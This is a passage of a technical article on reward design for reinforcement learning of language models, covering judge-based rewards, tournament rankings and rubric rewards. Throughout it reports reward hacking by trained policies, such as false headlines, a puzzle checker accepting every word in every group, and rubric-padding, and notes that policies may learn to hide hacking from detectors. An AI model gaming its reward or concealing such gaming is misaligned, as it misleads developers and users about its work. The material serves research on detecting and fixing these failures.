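Corbitt repaired the reward by adding a language-model judge that reads the title and the story. If the story does not support everything in the title, the score is zero. Otherwise the predicted votes count as before. He reports that this solved the problem and that training then went smoothly. The repair required one new rule from a person, but no further votes or labelled examples.

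Setting the score to zero is safer than deducting a fixed amount. With a penalty of 50 votes, the layoffs title would still have earned 130, far more than an honest title with 3.

Even so, the second judge has to be quite reliable. If it wrongly accepts the layoffs title a fraction q of the time, that title earns 180q votes on average. This is more than 3 whenever q is above 1.7%, so one mistake in 50 would make the false title the better choice. Replacing the predicted votes with their natural logarithm would compress the reward and raise this threshold to about 21%.

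The repair also requires restarting training. If training had continued from the policy that wrote only the layoffs title, the second judge would have given every attempt zero, and a group of equal scores provides no learning signal under GRPO. Corbitt usually changes the judge and runs the training again.

A bad title can still pass this check, for example by picking out the one alarming sentence in a long and otherwise dull story. Corbitt says he nearly always fixes a hack by adding a judge that heavily penalises the specific pattern, which works for patterns that somebody has noticed. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that when a hacking detector becomes part of the reward, the policy may learn to hide its hacking from the detector.

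Some theory supports repeated repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* analyses a method that trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences about what the policy does, and corrects the reward. Under its assumptions, total regret after T rounds grows only with the square root of T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory. In the headline case, whether the story supports the headline would have to be one of those features from the start, but Corbitt didn't discover that he needed it until the policy had ignored it.

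### Connections: a gap in hand-written code

Corbitt's other example, the Connections puzzle, used a checking program instead of a learned reward. When the reward rose sharply, the engineer running the training announced that they had solved the game. The team didn't discover until they read the answers that the model was putting every word into every group, which the program accepted.

The program presumably worked correctly on answers with four words in each group, so a test on ordinary solutions would have found no errors, just as a test on human titles would not have revealed the problem with the vote predictor. In both cases, the policy began producing a kind of output that the developer hadn't thought to test. Writing the reward by hand therefore doesn't by itself prevent exploitation.

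Code is still easier to inspect and fix once somebody suspects a problem. A programmer can read the checker, see that it never counts the words in a group and close that gap completely with one more line. Nobody can read a vote predictor's weights this way to find which other false titles it would overrate.

### Short runs and reading the outputs

Corbitt now leads a training team at CoreWeave, the cloud company that bought OpenPipe. In the interview he described how the team develops a judge with its customers. The customer first writes down what good and bad outputs look like. A judge then scores a batch of outputs, and the customer reads a few that scored very high and a few that scored very low. If the customer disagrees with the scores, the team revises the judge's prompt.

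After a few rounds of this, the team trains for 30 or 40 steps, usually long enough for the reward to start rising, and the customer again reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A typical problem is that the answers have become much too long because the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The team revises the prompt and does another short run, typically three to eight times in all. After that, it trains for hundreds or thousands of steps, until progress levels off.

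Corbitt says that reward hacking is easier to deal with than badly chosen goals in general, because a policy that has found a trick will use it as often as it can. A developer who reads a random sample of outputs after 50 or 100 steps is therefore likely to see it. This works for hacks that have already spread. If half of all outputs contain the trick, the chance that none of ten random outputs contains it is about one in a thousand, but if only 5% do, the chance is 60%. Reading the highest-scoring outputs improves the odds of finding the trick, since a successful hack gets a high score by definition.

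Short runs alone would probably not have been enough in his two examples. The Connections hack took off around step 40, at the very end of a short run, and the headline hack appeared at step 100 at the earliest. Someone also has to keep reading outputs during the long run.

Deng and colleagues provide broader evidence from 325 runs in which small models learned to solve programming problems in environments with known loopholes. They found that a hack that is rare at first can spread quickly, which fits Corbitt's description. They define a hack's onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts use it. The timing of onset varied even between repeated runs with the same settings, and a policy that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. A short run without hacking is therefore weak evidence about the next run. The study also covered only loopholes that the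 researchers knew how to detect.

A reader also has to recognise the trick. Anyone can see that a story about databases should not have a title about Google, but a plausible false answer is harder to spot. An experiment at Meta and Yale produced deceptive outputs that strong judges missed. Corbitt's evidence comes from small models on narrow tasks where the customer knows what a good answer looks like, often with three or four tool calls per attempt.

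He has also become more optimistic. In the 2025 talk he said that a policy will almost always find a way to exploit its reward if it trains for long enough. In 2026 he said that after the obvious problems are fixed, the policy eventually "runs out of things to reward hack on". Both statements can be true if several rounds of revision remove every exploit that a small model can find in a run of ordinary length, but he gives no measurements showing that they do.

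The procedure also depends on cheap training. Corbitt's runs cost between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, so he can change the judge and start again. He acknowledges that a frontier laboratory cannot do this with a run that costs hundreds of millions. He suspects that hacks in the largest models are still fairly easy to detect, but that developers may have to wait until the next version of the model to fix them.

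Deng and colleagues try to reduce this cost by predicting, before the expensive run begins, when hacking will take over. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion. The simulator's estimate of the median onset was off by 11%, while an estimate from five real runs of the larger model was off by 24%. They also used the simulator to order the training problems, and with the orders it selected, training continued almost twice as long before hacking took over.

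## ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO: rewards from head-to-head comparisons

Corbitt's vote predictor scored each title separately, and many judges score attempts the same way. Once the policy has improved, most attempts are fairly good and such a judge gives them nearly the same score, so its random errors can determine the update.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) call this problem discriminative collapse. They had a judge score the attempts in a training group many times. The scores fell in a narrow band, and repeated scores for the same attempt varied about as much as scores for different attempts. Since the judge's noise also contributes to the spread between attempts, little of that spread can reflect real differences in quality. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it therefore magnifies mostly noise.

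RULER shows the judge the whole group of attempts in one request. ArenaRL, released in January 2026, instead shows it two at a time and ranks the group by a knockout tournament.

### A bracket of eight attempts

The policy produces one attempt, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next token. It samples the other attempts at random so that they differ.

For each comparison, the judge receives the task, a rubric and two attempts, including their reasoning, tool calls and final answers. It scores both attempts twice, the second time with their order swapped, and ArenaRL adds up the scores. People wrote the rubric and its weights. For travel planning, the search process counts for 60% and the answer for 40%.

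One of the test requests is for a two-day hiking trip from Chengdu for two people, with a budget of 600 yuan each. With eight attempts at it, the tournament runs as follows:

1. The judge compares the anchor with each of the other seven attempts. The resulting scores put all eight in order, from seed 1 to seed 8.
2. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 3 meets 6, 4 meets 5, and 2 meets 7. This keeps the apparently strongest attempts from eliminating each other early.
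3. The four winners play two semi-finals and a final.
4. Attempts that last longer rank higher. Accumulated scores settle the order of those that went out in the same round.

The rank then becomes a reward, where the best of N attempts has rank 0:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

Suppose that seed 5 beats seed 4 in the first round and seed 2 beats seed 1 in the final, with no other upsets. If the accumulated scores otherwise follow the seeding, the results are:

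| Attempt | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2, won the final | 0 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| Seed 1, lost the final | 1 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| Seed 3, lost a semi-final | 2 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| Seed 5, lost a semi-final | 3 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| Seed 4, lost in the first round | 4 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Seed 6, lost in the first round | 5 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| Seed 7, lost in the first round | 6 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
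| Seed 8, lost in the first round | 7 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

Every first-round loser gets a negative advantage, and every first-round winner gets a positive one. A single match therefore decides whether training encourages or discourages an attempt, however close the match was. In the published algorithm, the attempt listed second wins a tie, and in the first round that is the lower seed.

For a group of eight attempts, seeding takes seven comparisons and the bracket another seven, for a total of 14. Comparing every pair would take 28. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these totals to 28 and 56 calls, whereas scoring each attempt alone takes eight calls and RULER takes one. The difference between the tournament and comparing every pair grows with the group size. With 16 attempts, the tournament needs 30 comparisons instead of 120.

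Zhang and colleagues say that the bracket estimates advantages nearly as accurately as exhaustive comparison. They support this by comparing the performance of policies trained with each format, which is a less direct test than checking whether the rankings agree. On their travel benchmark, the policy trained with the seeded bracket won 32.5% of its comparisons with reference attempts, and the one trained with all 28 pairs won 32.9%. Ranking by the anchor comparisons alone gave 27.8%, and a double-elimination tournament without seeding gave 30.2%. The benchmark has only 250 tasks, so chance could produce a gap of two or three points. The bracket seems good enough for training, but the evidence for choosing seeding over double elimination is weak.

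### What ArenaRL achieved

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. They then measured how often its attempts beat reference attempts by stronger commercial models, excluding ties. With groups of 16, ArenaRL reached 41.8% on travel planning. GRPO with a judge that scored each attempt alone reached 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning, and a variant called GSPO reached 17.2%. On research reports, ArenaRL reached 64.3% and the other two 25.2% each. Alibaba also reports that an unnamed "core business metric" for open-ended planning on Amap rose from 69% to 80%.

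These gaps are large, but the comparison was uneven. ArenaRL's judge saw the whole attempt, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO saw only the final answer, and the final evaluation scored both the process and the answer. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, provides a fairer test by including Pref-GRPO, which compares all pairs but shows the judge only final answers. Pref-GRPO reached 32.2% on travel planning, about twice GRPO's figure, so comparing answers instead of scoring each one separately probably accounts for much of the gain.

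In the research results, the model trained with ArenaRL produced a valid answer to 99% of the questions. The one trained with GRPO did so for only 17%, down from 32% before reinforcement learning. Many attempts ran out of room before reaching an answer. GRPO's win rate of 25.2% is therefore based on about 17 answers. Near-equal scores don't explain this failure well, because a judge that reads one attempt at a time can easily tell a missing answer from a complete one. The GRPO run may have had some other problem.

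### Tournament-GRPO: repeated tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) drops the anchor and the seeding and instead runs several tournaments for each group. Each tournament starts by shuffling eight attempts. The judge then picks one winner from each pair or, in another version, two from each set of four. Every win earns a point, and the winners go on until one or two remain. The software adds up the points from all the tournaments and rescales them so that the lowest total in the group becomes 0 and the highest 1. An attempt in the required format gets one more point.

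A single tournament of pairs gives eight attempts 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. If all have the right format, the champion's advantage is +2.02 and each first-round loser's is −0.83. Unlike ArenaRL, this scoring leaves the four first-round losers tied. Repeating the tournament gives a good attempt that met the best one early another chance.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer research questions with web search. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question in advance. After one pass through the training data, the model trained with the best tournament setting scored 52.28 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-written research tasks. It scored 46.25 when trained with exhaustive pairwise comparison and 42.79 with the best method that scored each answer separately. After two passes, the scores were 55.09, 50.57 and 50.71, in the same order.

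These headline figures are flattering because they come from the best of ten tournament settings. The average of all ten was 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, only about one point above exhaustive pairs each time. More tournaments didn't reliably help. With pairs, three tournaments per group led after one pass but fell to 47.81 after two, while four tournaments rose from 46.33 to 55.04. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of this variation is probably chance. The safer conclusion is that repeated tournaments work about as well as exhaustive pairs and can use less compute.

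Three tournaments of pairs need 21 judge calls per question, compared with 28 for all pairs, and the training run took 68 hours instead of 89. A single tournament needs only seven calls but still took 60 hours, while scoring each answer on its own took about 11 hours on average. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to training time, probably because each call contains several long answers and each round has to wait for the previous one.

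### ArenaFlow: from a rank to single steps

Like basic GRPO, ArenaRL gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. *ArenaFlow*, published in September 2026, keeps the seeded bracket but also has the judge identify the pivotal steps in each winning attempt. Steps identified in later rounds get more weight because they helped beat stronger opponents. The weight of round m out of D is proportional to exp(η · m/D), where η sets how steeply the weights rise.

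For each step k, the software adds up the weights of the rounds in which the judge named it. It then divides by the highest total in that attempt, which gives a credit g_k between 0 and 1. The advantage of the step is

A_k = A + max(A, 0) · g_k

where A is the advantage of the whole attempt. Take the champion of the eight-attempt bracket, with A = 1.53, and let η be 1. A step that the judge named in all three rounds gets 3.06. One named only in the final gets 2.21, one named only in the first round 1.88, and one never named 1.53. In attempts with a negative advantage, all steps get the same advantage, so the method can't single out the step that ruined a plan.

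To check the judge, three people labelled the pivotal steps in 200 comparisons. They agreed with 82% of the steps the judge had named, and the judge found 77% of the steps they considered pivotal.

ArenaFlow scored 55.4% on travel planning, compared with 35.9% for a version of ArenaRL trained without the worked examples. Most of this gain seems to come from ArenaFlow's memory, which stores short written strategies from winning attempts and adds the three most useful to the agent's prompt. The score fell to 41.2% without this memory, but only to 48.6% without step credit.

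### Who judged the final results

If the judge that trained a policy also evaluates it, a high score may mean only that the policy has learned what that judge scores highly. ArenaRL and ArenaFlow used Qwen3-Max as the training judge. Their main evaluations averaged verdicts from Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet under the same criteria, so half of each result came from the training judge. Zhang and colleagues report a check in which the evaluators' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time. Tournament-GRPO's main results came entirely from its training judge, Qwen2.5-72B.

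Both groups also ran tests with other evaluators. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Cambridge and the French company Mistral AI, used tournament rewards to train a model with 8 billion parameters. It tested the model on mathematics, science and programming problems with checkable answers, so no judge decided the final score. The table compares rewards from head-to-head comparisons with rewards from scoring each attempt separately. Higher is better, but figures in different rows are on different scales.

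| Training method and test | Training judge | Final evaluator | Compared | Scored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL, travel planning | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.8 | 16.4 |
| ArenaRL, DeepResearch Bench | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 28.6 |
| Tournament-GRPO with pairs, DeepResearch Bench | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 42.4–52.3 | 36.0–42.8 |
| The same Tournament-GRPO models | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B | 38.6–43.1 | 24.2–33.5 |
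| All pairs, checkable problems | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Known answers and program tests | 51.6 | 47.3 |

Comparisons keep their advantage under each change of evaluator. For Tournament-GRPO, the advantage is larger under Qwen3-30B, although this model comes from the same developer as the training judge and may share some of its preferences. However, three tournaments per group, the best of the four tournament settings under the training judge, came third under Qwen3-30B.

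The last row is the most convincing, because a policy can't raise its score there by pleasing a judge. The gain of 4.3 points is much smaller than ArenaRL's on travel planning. Part of the 4.3-point gain may come from the coarse scale in the other condition, where the judge could give an attempt only 0, 0.5 or 1.

### The cost of forcing a winner

Near-equal scores are sometimes correct. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of head-to-head comparisons. When it scored the answers separately, its preference changed in only 9% of cases. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in Tournament-GRPO, was among the models tested and rarely called a tie, even between answers of equal quality. A tournament may therefore separate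 good attempts by their tone, and the policy can learn the tone that wins.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't help with this problem, which Tripathi and colleagues found even after swapping, but it does help with position bias. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of the questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority. If that happened independently in each of a bracket's four first-round matches, noise alone would cause at least one upset in 44% of groups. ArenaRL adds two scores per attempt, which should lower this figure but doubles the number of calls.

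A judge can also be consistent about every pair and still not produce a ranking, because its preferences may be non-transitive: it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such cycles in about 4% of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge when the three models that wrote the answers clearly differed in ability, and in 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Position bias caused some of the cycles, but not all.

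A group of eight contains 56 possible sets of three, so a rate of 8.5% would mean nearly five cycles per group. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner of a bracket depends on the pairings. C wins if A meets B first, but A wins if B meets C first. Exhaustive comparison would give each of the three one win. Xu and colleagues also found that a ranking can change with the choice of anchor, the model that all the others are compared against, which is a reason for caution about seeding by a single anchor. Tournament-GRPO's reshuffling averages over different pairings, which may be its main advantage over one fixed bracket.

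Ranks also discard how good the attempts are. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With ArenaRL's ranks, the success gets only +1.53, and three of the failures get positive advantages of up to +1.09. As with RULER, the advantages don't show whether the group as a whole was good or bad.

Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the answer check when some attempts pass and others fail, and holding a tournament only when all pass or all fail. This raised their average score from 51.6 to 53.5, but the method requires an answer check. Without one, the rewards are even less useful for tracking progress than RULER's scores, because the average rank in a group never changes, so the *Tournament-GRPO* team had to track progress on a separate benchmark.

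## Rubrics as Rewards: written criteria, and how training exploits them

A judge can score each answer against written criteria. Unlike tournament ranks, these scores can be compared across training, and people can read and correct the criteria. RULER applies one short default rubric to every task, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Developers have since used rubrics for agents that work in software too.

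### Criteria, verdicts and a weighted sum

Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, and its weight reflects its importance. A judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. It doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because all attempts in a group share one rubric.

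Some criteria describe a fault and have a negative weight. A common way to handle them is to give credit when the fault is absent:

r = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

One question in the team's medical data concerns a man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? In the reference answer, a standard formula gives a total requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended first dose is about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, including these four:

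- The answer applies the formula correctly (weight 5).
- It recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5).
- It explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (weight 4).
- It does not mention the risks of rapid correction (weight −1).

The table shows how four possible answers score on these criteria alone. The last column uses the weights the team used when training with the weighted sum: 1.0 for each of the first two criteria (labelled essential in the rubric), 0.7 for the third and 0.9 for avoiding the fault.

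| Answer | Reward, weights as written | Reward, training weights |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, recommended dose, reason and warning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same without the warning | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Recommended dose and reason only | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Formula, then a recommendation to give all 780 mEq | 0.33 | 0.28 |

The last answer recommends more than five times the reference dose and still earns about a third of the reward. If every other attempt in its group met none of the criteria, GRPO would reinforce this answer. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum only deducts points for the miss. Setting the reward to zero, as Corbitt did for headlines that the story didn't support, would enforce the rule.

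Negative criteria are also easy to word badly. The one above describes a fault, so a "yes" should lower the score. A criterion for a chemistry question, also with a weight of −1, is worded as a requirement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a "yes" should raise the score. Software that handles both the same way will score one of them backwards.

### Who writes the rubrics

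Rubrics written by experts are scarce, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. The models saw each question with a reference answer from an existing dataset, and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Much of what a rubric rewards therefore comes from the reference answer. If the dose of 150 mEq in the reference answer were wrong, the rubric would penalise every answer that gave the correct dose.

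Rubrics as Rewards trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10, rather than from the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric, this version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

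GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect that judge's preferences. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because its questions have known answers.

A further experiment shows how much the reference answers contribute. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
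|---|---|
| Overall score, no reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Good reference answers could therefore provide about two thirds of the improvement without a rubric. The rubrics written by the model did about as well as those written by physicians, but only when the model had a reference answer.

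Rubrics as Rewards also tested using the same four criteria for every prompt, namely whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and useful. This worked less well than criteria written for each prompt, which is a reason for caution about default rubrics like RULER's. However, RULER's judge can compare attempts with one another, which the judge in this test could not do.

Removing the negative criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has trouble predicting the mistakes that matter most. The inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

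Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, automated rubric writing further and produced about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. The team, led from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, first had a model draft criteria from the question, a sample answer and a list of design rules. They then merged drafts from several models to reduce any one model's blind spots. Finally, a model compared two high-scoring answers and added stricter criteria that could separate them. Medical and writing prompts ended up with more than 30 criteria on average.

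Each stage raised the HealthBench score of Qwen3-14B when it was trained on medical prompts. Rubrics from a single model gave a score of 60.9. Adding the design rules and sample answers raised it to 63.8, merging to 65.0 and the stricter criteria to 66.2. With supervised training on selected answers beforehand, the score reached 69.3, above GPT-5's 67.2. This lead doesn't show that the small model was as capable as GPT-5 overall, because on GPQA-Diamond, where a program can check the answers, the version trained on science prompts scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

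Li and colleagues also tested negative criteria but dropped them because they lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria. The remaining criteria only award points. For example, the published rubric for a patient whose foot turns red after ankle surgery gives 10 points for explaining the effect of gravity on blood flow, 10 for listing warning signs and 5 for mentioning that physical therapy will help, among other criteria. An answer can earn all of these points and still include a false statement that no criterion covers.

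### Telling excellent answers from good ones

The third stage of RubricHub resembles a method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had justified mathematically. They consider training that maximises a score r but penalises drift from the original model π₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is a policy that gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

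Training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 0.1, the factor for a score of 0.95 is 90 times the factor for a score of 0.5. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

This makes the judge's mistakes about the best answers much more harmful. Suppose true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the untrained model averages 0.5. With β = 0.1, training with a perfect judge raises the average to 0.90. If the judge ranks the worst half of answers in reverse order, the average still reaches 0.90, but if it ranks the best half in reverse order, the average reaches only 0.60. As the penalty weakens and the policy follows the judge more closely, that 0.60 falls back towards 0.5.

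The answers that matter here are the ones the judge ranks highest, and these may not be good. Corbitt's vote predictor might have ranked excellent and good human titles perfectly and still given the false layoffs title the highest score. A rubric that separates excellent answers from good ones fixes only one way the top of the ranking can be wrong.

To improve a rubric, Zhang and colleagues use it to score a pool of answers from strong models, then have GPT-4.1 write criteria that distinguish the best two. They then repeat the process with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rubrics from each stage. For each stage, the table shows how often the resulting model beat the developer's own trained version, and how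 often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two strong answers was better.

| Rubric | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
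| The same, from more varied models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates may overstate the gain. The HealthBench score, which is based on physicians' criteria, rose less, from 0.30 with the first rubric to 0.35 with the last. Even the refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the strong pairs, partly because the team counted ties as errors. In longer runs, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse. Policies trained with the refined rubrics also got worse, but much later.

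### A training judge against a panel of three

A falling benchmark score doesn't show whether the problem lies with the judge or the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026, separates the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts were not used in training, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's therefore comes from how the judges applied the rubric.

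The team measured exploitation every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 10, 8 and 5, and the whole panel rejects only the one weighted 8, the rate is 8/23, or 35%. The team regards its figures as lower bounds because a credit counts toward the rate only if every panel member rejects it.

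| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

A judge can agree with the panel 92% of the time and still be wrong in 15% to 21% of the credits it gives. The untrained policy earned only about a quarter of the available medical credit from the panel, so wrong credits for 5% of all criteria are a much larger share of the credits given.

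The exploitation rate can also rise simply because real improvements run out and mistakes make up a larger share of what is new. That alone doesn't explain the results, because the total scores also diverged. The score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept climbing, while the panel's score on the medical prompts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

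HealthBench, graded by a different model, GPT-4.1, provides an outside check. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but it is 19% by their own scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end. Neither run counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because both policies finished better than they started. Still, a developer who watched only the training score would have picked a worse version of the weak-judge policy than the one at step 200.

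The panel is an imperfect standard too. Medical and science experts marked which criteria each answer met in a separate set of answers. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1), GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. Each training setup had only one run, so the exact step at which the decline began could vary.

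### Three ways of earning false credit

The team used GPT-5.4 to describe the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits and sorted them into three types. The rubric for the red foot can illustrate these types.

In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, one criterion requires the answer to connect the redness to the surgery, the time in a cast and the early recovery period. A judge would be wrong to give full credit to an answer that mentions only the surgery.

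In another 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. For example, another criterion requires the answer to mention that surgery can affect the nerves that control blood vessels. "Your body is still adjusting" might suggest this to a generous reader, but doesn't state it.

The remaining 29% were loose matches, in which the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific claim. For example, "watch for any changes" might be credited as a list of warning signs.

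GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and throughout training. The grading instructions already told the judges to reject a criterion unless every part of it was met, so repeating this more firmly may not help much. Splitting compound criteria would prevent the most common mistake. RubricHub's design rules call for one requirement per criterion, but the example about surgery, cast and recovery shows that its models didn't always follow this rule.

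### A warning sign without a second judge

Running three expensive models at every check isn't always practical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure that needs only the policy itself, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to a prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is the average difference per token:

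Δ = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)]

If the average log-probability is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy already tends to write the sort of answer it would write if it were given the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, both peaked at step 250, while the training judge's score was still rising near the end. The measure also worked for the larger policies. Judged by panel score, stopping at the gap's peak had a modest benefit in the three weak-judge medical runs. It lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the training score's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

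In the same experiment, the untrained model earned 0.75 from the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. This was about twice the highest score that training with GPT-4o-mini reached without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it knew them, so much of what it had to learn was which criteria a rubric would probably contain.

However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric. If following the rubric makes answers worse, the decline will look like progress.

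### When the rubric is the problem

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by having the panel compare the original model with the one trained under GPT-OSS-120B on medical prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, both on the RubricHub prompts and on HealthBench:

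| Quality | RubricHub, original | RubricHub, trained | HealthBench, original | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The content of the rubrics suggests why. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to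 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

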